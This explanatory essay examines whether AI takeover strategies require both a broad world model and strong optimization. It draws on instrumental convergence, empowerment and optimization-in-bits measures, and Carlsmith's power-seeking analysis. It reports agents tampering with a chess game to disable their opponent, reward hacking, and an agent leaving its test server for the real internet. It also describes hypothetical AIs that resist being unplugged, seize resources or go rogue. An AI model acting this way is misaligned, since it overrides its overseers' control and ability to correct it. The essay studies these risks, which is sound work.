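# Whether catastrophic AI strategies require both broad world models and strong optimization

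## The question and the ideas behind it

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a future system might seize money, computing power or political control, or deceive the people who oversee it, and that humanity could suffer very large and lasting harm as a result. They disagree about what a system would need in order to do this. A common view is that it would need both a broad model of how the world works and a strong search for actions that serve some goal. Others think that one of these is enough, though they do not all pick the same one.

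Some existing programs have roughly one of the two ingredients, strong optimization or a broad world model. A chess engine plays out moves and replies across millions of positions, scores the results, and chooses the move that leads to the best one. Its world model, meaning whatever it represents about how things work and can use to predict the results of actions, covers only chess. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the person who can close the program. A large language model is close to the reverse. It learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and in doing so picks up a great deal about banks, server rentals, office politics and fraud. But when it merely continues a passage that someone has typed, it produces one likely word after another, with little or no comparison of what different continuations would cause.

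Neither system, as it stands, seems able to try to take resources or mislead the people in charge of it. The engine searches hard, but renting a second computer is not among the options it compares. The language model can describe how to rent one and what to tell the finance department, but while it only continues text, nothing selects its words according to what they would achieve. Combining the two could change that, but a smaller change to either one might also be enough. An engineer could let the engine choose how many processors to use as well as which move to play. Someone could ask the language model to continue a story about a machine that lies to its owners, and pass the output straight to a computer that carries it out. Much of the dispute is about whether changes like these are enough.

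### Agents, policies, rewards and objectives

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually many times in a row, to bring about some result. Definitions differ in what else they require. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) judges agency by behavior, so a chess program shows agency because it moves reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and we don't have to assume that it wants to win. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires goals in the external world, beliefs about that world, and behavior that follows from both, which excludes the chess program. The definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also excludes it, because it covers only software with a language model at its core and requires that software to keep track of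 earlier steps, carry out plans, and change its environment through outside tools.

Language models are not particularly agentic on their own, as Tarsney notes, but developers turn them into parts of agents. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and other software executes the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in current models, recounts an experiment in which researchers told such agents to win against a chess engine. Some agents that were losing manipulated the game and disabled their opponent. They had the same objective as the engine, but their world model covered more than chess and they could do more than move pieces.

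A system's action space is the set of outputs or moves open to it. For a language-model agent, it consists largely of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, points out that an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for the job, such as one that sends email or cryptocurrency. A system's reach, by contrast, is the set of outcomes its actions can bring about, whether or not the system represents them. A program that adjusts valves at a water plant could poison a town without any model of towns.

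A policy is a rule that gives the action a system will take, or the probability of each action, in every situation it might meet. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as turning the heating on below 20 degrees. A chess engine's policy covers every legal position, and the engine works out its move when a position comes up. A policy doesn't specify how the system chooses its actions, so the same policy could come from planning, which means comparing the predicted later consequences of actions, or from habits that training has fixed in advance.

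A reward is a number that a training process assigns to behavior, and training makes behavior with higher rewards more common. The reward stands in for what the designers care about, but a system can earn a high reward without achieving it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an example from earlier work in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head.

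An objective is the result that a system's choices promote once it is acting. It can differ from the reward used in training, though people often treat the two as the same. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue keys as well as opened chests, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nobody had intended this, since the reward made keys useful only for opening chests.

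An objective doesn't have to exist as a formula inside the machine, either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to work out which actions would serve its objectives and then carries them out, or does something close enough that this description predicts its behavior. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires do not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chose the words to promote an objective of its own.

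### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation for why an agent with a harmless objective would take resources is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, based only on games won against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so actions that keep the robot running score higher than letting a roboticist unplug it. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, permanently stopping the roboticist scores higher still. Money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing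 power would improve the robot's play, so robbing banks and breaking into computers also score well. The utility function has no penalty for any of these actions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, while very smart adults kept arguing against it.

One of the adults' better objections is that real chess programs are nothing like the robot. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so strategies in the outside world are impossible for it by definition. The writer concedes that this changes if the designers widen that space, and that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that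 can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

The robot and the ordinary engine both have an objective that covers only chess, but the robot's world model also includes plugs, roboticists and banks, and its action space lets it act on them. "Breadth" can therefore mean how much a system's world model, action space or objective covers, and Omohundro's argument requires only the objective to be narrow. He expected learning and self-improvement to take systems far from their starting design. Even so, the published transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), bases the reasoning about self-modification on a system with "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". A program that models only the board cannot model the effects of changing its own code.

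In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its name and its most quoted form. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are useful as means to a great many different final goals, in many different situations, because an agent that has them is more likely to get what it wants. Bostrom calls these things instrumental values and infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would destroy humanity if it expected this to yield more digits than cooperating. This prediction assumes that the agent can form that expectation and will choose the option it expects to yield more digits.

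Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that later summaries tend to omit. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. An agent that cannot easily gather resources, or that has rivals of similar power, may find that gathering more is not worthwhile. But a modest goal does not necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as doing so had no downside.

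Philosophers have since questioned the step from what would be useful to what agents will do. Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. He would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish this, which is different from showing that it is false. Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He adds that without information about an agent's final goals, one often cannot say which of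 its options gives it more power, though the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Several groups have also tried to turn the informal thesis into theorems about the options that power keeps open.

### Outcomes and strategies

A catastrophic outcome is very large and lasting harm to humanity, whatever its cause. A catastrophic strategy is a course of action that would lead to such an outcome and is selected because it gains power or resources or misleads overseers. The water-plant program that poisons a town through a faulty sensor does serious harm without a strategy. The chess-playing agents that disabled their opponent did use a strategy on a small scale, since they tampered in order to win, but they did negligible harm.

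Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent would also work against the people trying to contain it. He considers power-seeking the most likely route to an existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people step in, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to stop it in time. How convincing this is depends on how fast and how reversible one expects the damage to be. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses, which replicate without planning, are a closer analogy to a power-seeking agent than nuclear contamination is.

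Official discussions of AI risk often put both kinds of case under one name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, uses "loss of control" both for people passively ceding control to AI systems and for systems that actively undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. This makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other. Someone who says a narrow system could kill millions may be thinking of an accident or misuse, and someone who replies that a narrow system would never plot against its owners may also be right.

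"Selected" can mean selected by the system, when it compares plans and takes the one that gains the most. It can also mean selected by the training process, which can reinforce a behavior because it earns reward, even if the system never represents why it does. The agent with the bucket on its head could have learned that behavior without any model of a person to fool. Optimization strength, meaning how selectively high-scoring options get picked from those available, can likewise describe a system while it runs or the process that trained it. A language model that merely continues text does little optimization while running, but it was produced by intense optimization in training.

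### Four claims

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire, but it is not sufficient, because a room full of oxygen does not burn by itself. A single counterexample is enough to disprove either kind of claim, so one ordinary fire without oxygen would show that oxygen is not necessary. In AI risk, necessary and sufficient conditions are easy to confuse. When Carlsmith decided how capable a system must be to fall within his argument, he chose a threshold that errs toward "necessary", and he doubted that any good threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

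Four claims about catastrophic strategies are in dispute:

- The joint claim: a catastrophic strategy needs both a broad world model and strong optimization. Each is necessary.
- The narrow-search claim: strong optimization is enough, even if the system's world model or action space is narrow.
- The breadth-alone claim: broad knowledge is enough, even if the system itself does no strong optimization.
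- The product claim: risk scales with breadth multiplied by optimization strength. If the other factor stays fixed, doubling either one doubles the risk.

Carlsmith's account comes close to the joint claim. Besides planning, he requires what he calls strategic awareness, a world model good enough to answer questions such as what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness because its models only cover the Go board. A language model with rich enough models would still have to use them to plan to meet his definition. But Carlsmith is defining the kind of system he worries about, and he says there are other ways to worry about AI.

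In the narrow-search and breadth-alone claims, "enough" is best read as meaning that the other ingredient is not needed when people actually use the system and its objective conflicts with theirs. It cannot mean enough in all circumstances, since a system with no connection to anything harms nobody. If either claim is true, the joint claim is false. The two claims are compatible, so a person could hold both and think there are two separate routes to the same result.

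The joint claim does not imply that a system with both ingredients is dangerous. According to *SysAdmin*, loss of control requires both capabilities and a propensity to use them against human control, and a well-informed agent that searches hard might have no such propensity. Nor does the joint claim imply the product claim. Both ingredients could be necessary while risk stays near zero until each passes some threshold, or while risk depends only on whichever is in shorter supply. The product claim assumes a particular mathematical relationship between the ingredients and risk, and also that breadth and optimization strength can be measured on scales that allow them to be multiplied.

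## How breadth and optimization are defined and measured

Testing the product claim requires scales for both breadth and optimization strength. Bits are a fairly natural scale for optimization strength. Breadth is harder to measure because a system can have a broad world model and a narrow action space, or the reverse, and its objective can be narrow in either case.

### Three kinds of breadth

A world model is broad if it represents many parts of the world well enough to predict what happens in them. An action space is broad if it contains many different outputs or moves. An objective is broad if many features of the world count toward its score in their own right. Omohundro's chess robot has a narrow objective because only winning games counts toward its score.

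Four familiar kinds of system combine these differently.

| System | What it models | What it can do | What its objective covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | Much of what people write about | Output any text in the target language | Whether the output means the same as the input |
| Go program | The board and the rules | Place a stone on a vacant point | Winning the game |
| Automated stock trader | Prices and trading records | Buy and sell many stocks | Profit |
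| Question-answering system confined to text | Much of what people write about | Output any text | Whether people rate the answer as good |

Drexler (2019) used the translation system in *Reframing Superintelligence* to argue that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. Google had trained translation networks on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations across languages. Drexler read this as a sign that the networks encoded meaning. He expected larger systems to benefit from knowing history, molecular biology and mathematics, none of which would widen their task. But he also thought that a similar understanding could create enormous risks if applied to unconstrained profit-making by autonomous corporations. The two cases differ only in the objective and the available actions. Today a single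 general-purpose language model can translate a contract, write code and search the web, so its prompt and training have to supply the limits that were built into a dedicated translation system.

A system can affect more of the world than it models. The stock trader may represent only prices, but its orders move capital toward some firms and away from others, which affects payrolls and factories that don't appear in its data. The question-answering system models far more of the world than the trader does, but it affects the world only through people who read its answers and act on them.

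The breadth of a world model is the hardest of the three to quantify. Drexler proposes an outer limit, which is that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Inference can take a system a little beyond its inputs, but nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit rules out a great deal for a vision system trained on photographs of machine parts, but very little for a model trained on a large share of the public internet.

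### Measuring reach

Reach is easier to measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a measure of an agent's situation that would work equally well for a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person with a bank account. They settled on how much control the agent has over what it will later sense. In their scheme the agent's next n actions are like a message, and its sensors n steps later are the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest amount of information about the actions that could show up in the sensors:

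E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is the later sensor reading. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it does.

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, H(S | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible value of H(S), which occurs when every reachable state is equally likely. This value is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows this and illustrates it with an agent in a maze that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Five steps allow 5^5 = 3,125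 sequences of actions. In open ground these lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log2(61), or about 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor, the same sequences lead to only six squares, which gives about 2.6 bits.

The original definition of empowerment counts only what the agent can sense, so it doesn't quite match reach. Klyubin and colleagues mention a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. The water-plant program would also score low if it had no sensor that registered the town. Some later researchers solve this by applying the same formula to states of the world instead of sensor readings.

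Knowledge affects empowerment too. Suppose a lamp has an on button and an off button, and somebody swaps the wiring at random every morning. An agent that can't tell which way the buttons are wired has no reliable control over the lamp, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can tell has one bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the general result that average empowerment never falls, and can rise, when an agent knows more about the state it is in. A better world model can therefore let an agent choose outcomes that it might otherwise have caused by accident.

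An agent may also use much less control than it has. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the most control an agent could have from a given state, from effective empowerment, the control its policy actually exerts. In their example, a hiker at the peak has many trails available but exercises that choice only by walking down one.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment for agents built on language models that are now a few generations old. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, although the rules, available moves and language model stayed the same. Effective empowerment therefore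 partly measures how well a system chooses, so potential empowerment is the better measure of reach.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues gave agents a shopping site's administration pages but made them find the login details first. Typing a valid password scored well above typing an invalid one, even though logging in carried no reward. This suggests the measure could flag moments when an agent gains access to something important. But high scores can also be misleading. One model scored high on a forum task because it left the test server for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test that nearly every model failed, the smallest models scored highest on the measure because their invalid requests produced a wide variety of error messages.

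Having more empowerment doesn't always put an agent in a better position. Ji and colleagues proved that, when the number of states is finite, empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a reward revealed later, provided that the possible rewards aren't skewed in some direction. If they are skewed, a highly empowered state can give no advantage. Salge and colleagues consider it a strength that an agent can compute empowerment from its immediate surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that develops a rival measure of power, treats this as a weakness, because empowerment misses important non-local information about what the agent controls.

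### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed judging an optimizer by how small a target it hits. Rank all the possible options by the optimizer's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. Then:

bits = −log2 (options at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all options)

A result counts as 3 bits of optimization if one option in eight is at least as good, and about 20 bits if one in a million is. Each extra bit means half as many options would have done as well.

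Random sampling gives a useful baseline. If a program draws n options at random from a very large set and keeps the best, then on average a share of 1/(n + 1) of all the options will be at least as good as the one it kept. That share corresponds to log2(n + 1) bits, or roughly log2(n), so a thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. (The average of the bits themselves is higher by about 0.8 when n is large, because lucky draws weigh more on a logarithmic scale.) A cleverer method that found an equally good option in fifty tries would score the same number of bits, because the measure does not account for effort.

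The number of options also limits how many bits a search can achieve. The best single option in a set of N makes up 1/N of the set, so choosing it is worth log2(N) bits, the most any search can reach. The nine opening moves in noughts and crosses allow at most 3.2 bits, the 361 in Go allow 8.5, and a passage of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 100 × log2(50,000), or about 1,561. A system may fall far short of this maximum. Against a perfect opponent, every opening move in noughts and crosses leads to a draw, so all nine are equally good and choosing any of them is worth zero bits.

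By this measure a text channel is not narrow, even though almost all strings of 100 random words are gibberish. If ordinary English left only 20 sensible choices for each word, 100 words would still allow about 430 bits, roughly fifty times as many as the first move in Go.

The comparison is uneven because it sets a single Go move against a whole passage of text. One word allows only 15.6 bits, while a Go player's first hundred moves allow about 800 if nobody captures any stones. Go is narrow because all its possible sequences of moves concern stones on a board, even though there are many of them. The text channel's 1,561 bits likewise measure its action space, and its reach depends on what happens to the text. If an operator reads the passage and only approves or rejects a proposal, the system's reach through that decision is at most one bit.

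A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. The objection has some merit. Doubling the list of options by adding worthless ones raises every result's score by one bit, although the optimizer does exactly what it did before. When a system always finds the best option, its score is the logarithm of the number of options. Breadth of action can therefore affect a score that is meant to measure selectiveness.

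One remedy is to state the starting point explicitly. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals using a default distribution over outcomes, which describes what to expect if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of default can greatly change the result. Suppose someone samples 1,000 passages from a language model and keeps the one that best serves some purpose. The selection amounts to about 10 bits of optimization relative to the model's usual output. If the default is instead random strings of words, and we again assume 20 sensible choices per word, the figure is about 1,140 bits, nearly all of which reflect the fact that the passage is in English.

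The measure also requires knowing what the optimizer prefers. Any string produced by 30 coin flips would count as 30 bits of optimization for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences to a mind should improve predictions of later events enough to justify the added assumption. He concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The ceiling and the sampling baseline are still useful because they show the most selection a given setup could involve.

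### Selection in training, search while running, and horizon

Measuring a system's results doesn't show whether the system itself searched for them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. An image classifier usually doesn't search either, because its training process did the searching that produced it.

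Hubinger and colleagues use Yudkowsky's bits to ask when training would produce a system that does its own searching. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization in total, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building in the ability to apply x bits of search while running costs f(x) of the training bits. The amount applied to each situation is then

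(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can apply P = 1,000 bits of optimization in total, and 100 of those bits are needed to produce a system that can apply 5 bits of its own by searching while it runs. With 10 kinds of situation, training alone gives each kind 100 bits, while adding search gives 90 + 5 = 95, so search does worse. With 1,000 kinds, training alone gives each kind 1 bit, while adding search gives 0.9 + 5 = 5.9. This is a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues say, and real situations overlap far more than it assumes. But it explains why simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, while the strongest Go programs of the time searched through possible moves during play.

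The boundary between searching and merely having been selected is not sharp. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search over a large space of strategies to a lookup table that lists an answer for every input. Between them are methods such as binary search, which still works through possibilities but exploits the structure of the problem, and calculus, which computes a solution directly. A language model that writes out several approaches and drops the weak ones is doing some search while running, even if training selected most of its habits.

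A system's horizon, or how far ahead it optimizes, is separate from how strongly it selects. A program that checks ten million offers for the lowest price today selects very strongly but looks no further ahead than the purchase. Someone choosing between two pension plans has a horizon of decades but exerts at most one bit of selection. A long horizon also doesn't require search while the system is running. AlphaGo includes a network that proposes moves without searching, and training shaped it to favor moves that lead to a win much later. The program's tree search then compares later positions explicitly.

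### Steinhardt's two axes

In a 2023 essay about abilities that might emerge as models grow, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defined optimization power by how widely a system searches, so a powerful optimizer considers "a large and diverse space of possible policies" for reaching its goal. He thought this usually came from choosing actions for their long-term consequences and having a broad domain of action. His main worry was that such systems would be more likely to exploit flaws in their rewards.

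Steinhardt placed four systems on the two axes. AlphaGo has a medium to long horizon and narrow breadth, since it can only make moves on a Go board. A stock trader trained by trial and error to maximize long-term profit has medium to wide breadth, because there are many stocks and trades can deprive a firm of capital or start a run. He gave it only a short to medium horizon because, without prior training on large amounts of data, it would probably not plan in a sophisticated way. Code-writing models such as OpenAI's Codex are in the middle on both axes. They plausibly plan to the end of a program, for example by setting up a variable that a later line will need. They can only output text, but the programs have effects when somebody runs them. The fourth system, a possible future assistant, has a long horizon because it pursues a person's long-term success and well-being, and wide breadth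 because it uses the internet and runs code. Agents with those tools now exist, though users mostly give them much narrower objectives.

Steinhardt's ratings for breadth of action follow something closer to how much of the world a system's outputs can affect than how many outputs it has. Codex has as many possible outputs as any other text system, yet he rates it no broader than the trader. He gives the world model no axis of its own and touches on it only when he remarks that the trader probably couldn't plan well without more prior training.

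His definition suits an essay about which systems to worry about, but it creates a problem for the dispute over the joint claim. If strong optimization means considering a large and diverse space of policies, then a system with a narrow action space cannot be a strong optimizer, however well it performs. The joint claim becomes partly true by definition, and the version of the narrow-search claim that concerns narrow action spaces becomes a contradiction. Yudkowsky separates breadth from optimization. He measures optimization in bits within any domain, and reserves "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient and works across domains.

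If optimization strength is the number of bits of selection from a fixed set of options against a stated default, and the three kinds of breadth are defined as above, then AlphaGo is a strong optimizer with a narrow world model, a narrow action space and a narrow objective. One part of the joint claim still follows from arithmetic alone, since a system with very few possible outputs cannot apply many bits of selection to them. But this limit rules out few systems, because even a single paragraph of text allows enough possible outputs for many bits of selection.

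Breadth and optimization are defined separately, but they can affect each other in practice. Drexler argues that strong optimization for a bounded task tends to remove knowledge the task doesn't need, because storing and using that knowledge takes resources. The model that Hubinger and colleagues propose implies that more varied tasks make it more worthwhile for a system to search while running. An engineer who changes one ingredient may therefore change the other unintentionally.

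Arithmetic and definitions don't settle whether strong selection needs a broad world model. A system that plans needs a model, because it compares consequences before they occur. Selection can also work by trying things and keeping what succeeds. Evolution produced plants that way, and neither evolution nor the plants had a model of anything. A training process can do the same with an AI system's behavior, as long as the behavior occurs during training and earns a reward. Trial and error could therefore select a strategy for taking power from humans only if some form of it appeared in training, whereas a planner with a good enough model of people could find one that nobody had tried.

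## The argument that both are needed

The main reason for thinking that a broad world model and strong optimization are far more dangerous together than apart is that a planner with a good model of people would not have to learn its strategy by trial and error. The argument for the joint claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can follow a catastrophic strategy only if the catastrophe lies within its reach.
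2. The system must represent the strategy, and what it would gain from it, in its world model.
3. The system must choose the strategy by comparing its consequences with those of other options.
4. Therefore, a catastrophic strategy needs both a broad world model and strong optimization.

Most of the materials for this argument come from Carlsmith's 2021 report, which focuses on systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, so it is roughly a requirement about reach. Strategic awareness corresponds to representing the strategy, and agentic planning to comparing consequences. But Carlsmith uses these properties only to pick out the systems that worry him most. The claim that catastrophic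 strategies require both broad world models and strong optimization rules out every other kind of system, so its premises must also hold for systems his definitions leave out.

### Reach

The catastrophe must be within a system's reach, almost by definition, since a plan that could never lead to one isn't a catastrophic strategy. Deciding what a system can reach is harder. The people who read a question-answering system's output can move money and unlock doors for it, and Carlsmith allows that such a system may be an agent that plans its answers. Reach can also grow while a strategy is under way. A system that persuades someone to give up a password can then do things that no list of its tools would have included. So reach has to cover what a system can bring about through other people and through any access it gains, which makes it hard to set an upper limit for any system that talks to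 people.

In a harder case, no single system can cause the catastrophe. A later essay by Carlsmith, on when to worry about power-seeking, uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He imagines that company A's best model goes rogue, people ask company B's model to help stop it, and B's model then goes rogue too, for its own reasons. Perhaps neither model could have disempowered humanity alone.

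Something similar can happen inside one product. The 2021 report describes a hypothetical set of programs that automates a chief executive's planning. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs optimize for higher earnings, although none does so alone. An inspector who examined each program separately might find broad knowledge in one and strong selection in another, and approve them all. The claim that a system needs both is plausible only if "system" means whatever set of programs produces the result.

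### Representing the strategy

OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it inside their room before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary example of an AI system discovering that resources are useful, but he is unsure how much planning to attribute to the agents. Training may have given them the habit of grabbing ramps without any representation of why ramps matter.

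A system can acquire resources without representing the benefits, as the hiders did. But the hiders could practice. An AI can't rehearse a takeover of the real world, so it would need a predictive model instead. Carlsmith similarly says that planning is especially useful in complex, novel environments that allow little trial and error. The premise therefore holds best for strategies that differ a lot from anything the system did in training.

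A mathematical result also gives reason to expect capable agents to have world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that are given a goal and perform nearly as well as possible on a large, varied set of simple goals, such as steering their surroundings into a chosen state. The original theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its surroundings and that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model, because an outsider can recover one from its choices.

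To see roughly how, imagine a sticky door and an agent that can aim either for the door to open on at least seven of ten pushes or for it to stay shut on at least four. A competent agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed. You can estimate how often the door opens by changing the numbers and watching when the agent switches goals, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a prediction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to less general agents.

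These theorems support the premise for agents that are competent at many things. They give much less support for narrow agents, because the recovered model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that could reach any Go position you named would contain a model of Go, but not necessarily one of its power supply. Even if an outsider can extract a model from a system's choices, the system may not use that model to make them.

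The premise also leaves open how broad the world model has to be. Meeting Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness takes some understanding of people and institutions, especially those that might intervene, but no knowledge of poetry or geology. A system could therefore meet it while knowing much less than a large language model. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that AI needs the same abilities humans use for a task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little big-picture understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

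### Comparing consequences

The premise that the system itself must compare consequences is the easiest to doubt. Carlsmith tends to assume it when he sets out his subject. His earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it take over. He adds that this assumption could be relaxed.

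In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) imagine an advanced AI whose behavior comes from many competing rules of thumb, each of which training has attached to certain situations. They expect that such an AI could still plan, since planning is a flexible way to solve problems and training can build it into a network that nobody designed to plan. Even if the AI couldn't plan, training would have kept the rules that were useful, and because power is useful for so many purposes, those rules may include dangerous ways of seeking it. Humans may be a parallel. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some would do so out of learned habit.

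A program can behave in sophisticated ways without clear evidence that it plans. AlphaStar, for example, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of the game StarCraft, but Carlsmith considered it an open question how much the program represents the long-term consequences of its moves and acts on them.

A defender of the joint claim could count training as the strong optimization. But nearly every modern AI system is intensely optimized in training, so this requirement would exclude almost nothing, leaving only the claim that a dangerous system needs a broad world model. To avoid this, defenders have to define strong optimization as search by the running system, and argue that learned habits could not carry a system through a long strategy in unfamiliar circumstances. Habits seem likely to fail in a sudden takeover against people who keep changing their defenses, but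 less likely to fail in a gradual one made of ordinary steps, such as winning contracts and making customers dependent, if training has rewarded each step.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a system without general planning may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though they say nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They suggest research on building AI that follows rules of thumb instead of planning.

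Carlsmith mentions another exception, in which an AI comes to value power for its own sake because power repeatedly helped it succeed in training. This AI could want power without considering what to use it for, but would still have to work out how to get it. He sets this case aside because it depends on specific guesses about what AI systems learn to want, while the usual argument is meant to cover a wide range of goals.

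Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion, because a system can compare options without strong optimization. Suppose one in a million of the plans a system might propose would succeed. It would need about a million random draws to find one, or roughly 20 bits of selection. If better knowledge made its proposals a thousand times more likely to succeed, it would need about a thousand draws, or 10 bits. If someone gave it a workable plan, choosing that plan over doing nothing would take one bit. The premises show that the system needs some search, but the amount depends on the quality of the options it compares. This is one reason to be cautious about any fixed threshold for "strong" optimization.

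### What else an agent needs

Carlsmith's later essay lists prerequisites for the standard kind of rogue behavior, in which an AI seeks power as a means to some other end. He sorts these prerequisites into agency, motivation and incentives. The table covers the first two groups, with agency in the top four rows.

| Prerequisite | What it requires | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | The system can search over plans, choose among them and carry them out | A thermostat |
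| Behavior driven by planning | Planning produces the behavior in question | A language model writes a decent business plan without weighing what its words will cause |
| Coherent execution | Later behavior sticks to the plan | Someone resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't |
| Consideration of rogue options | The search includes a plan for going rogue | An employee never thinks of embezzling |
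| Concern with outcomes | The system cares at least a little about causing something in the world | A system cares only about obeying a rule, whatever results |
| Long enough horizon | The system cares about a period long enough to gain power and use it | A coding task ends in ten minutes, too soon to profit from hacking into more computers |

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet several of these conditions, at least weakly. He expects future agents to meet all of them, or something close, because companies want AI that can run a week-long project or a whole business. He is less sure that agents will have long horizons. Many commercial tasks are short, though some are long, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow for five years. A model can also acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, a model trained to be harmless might learn to minimize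 harm even in the distant future.

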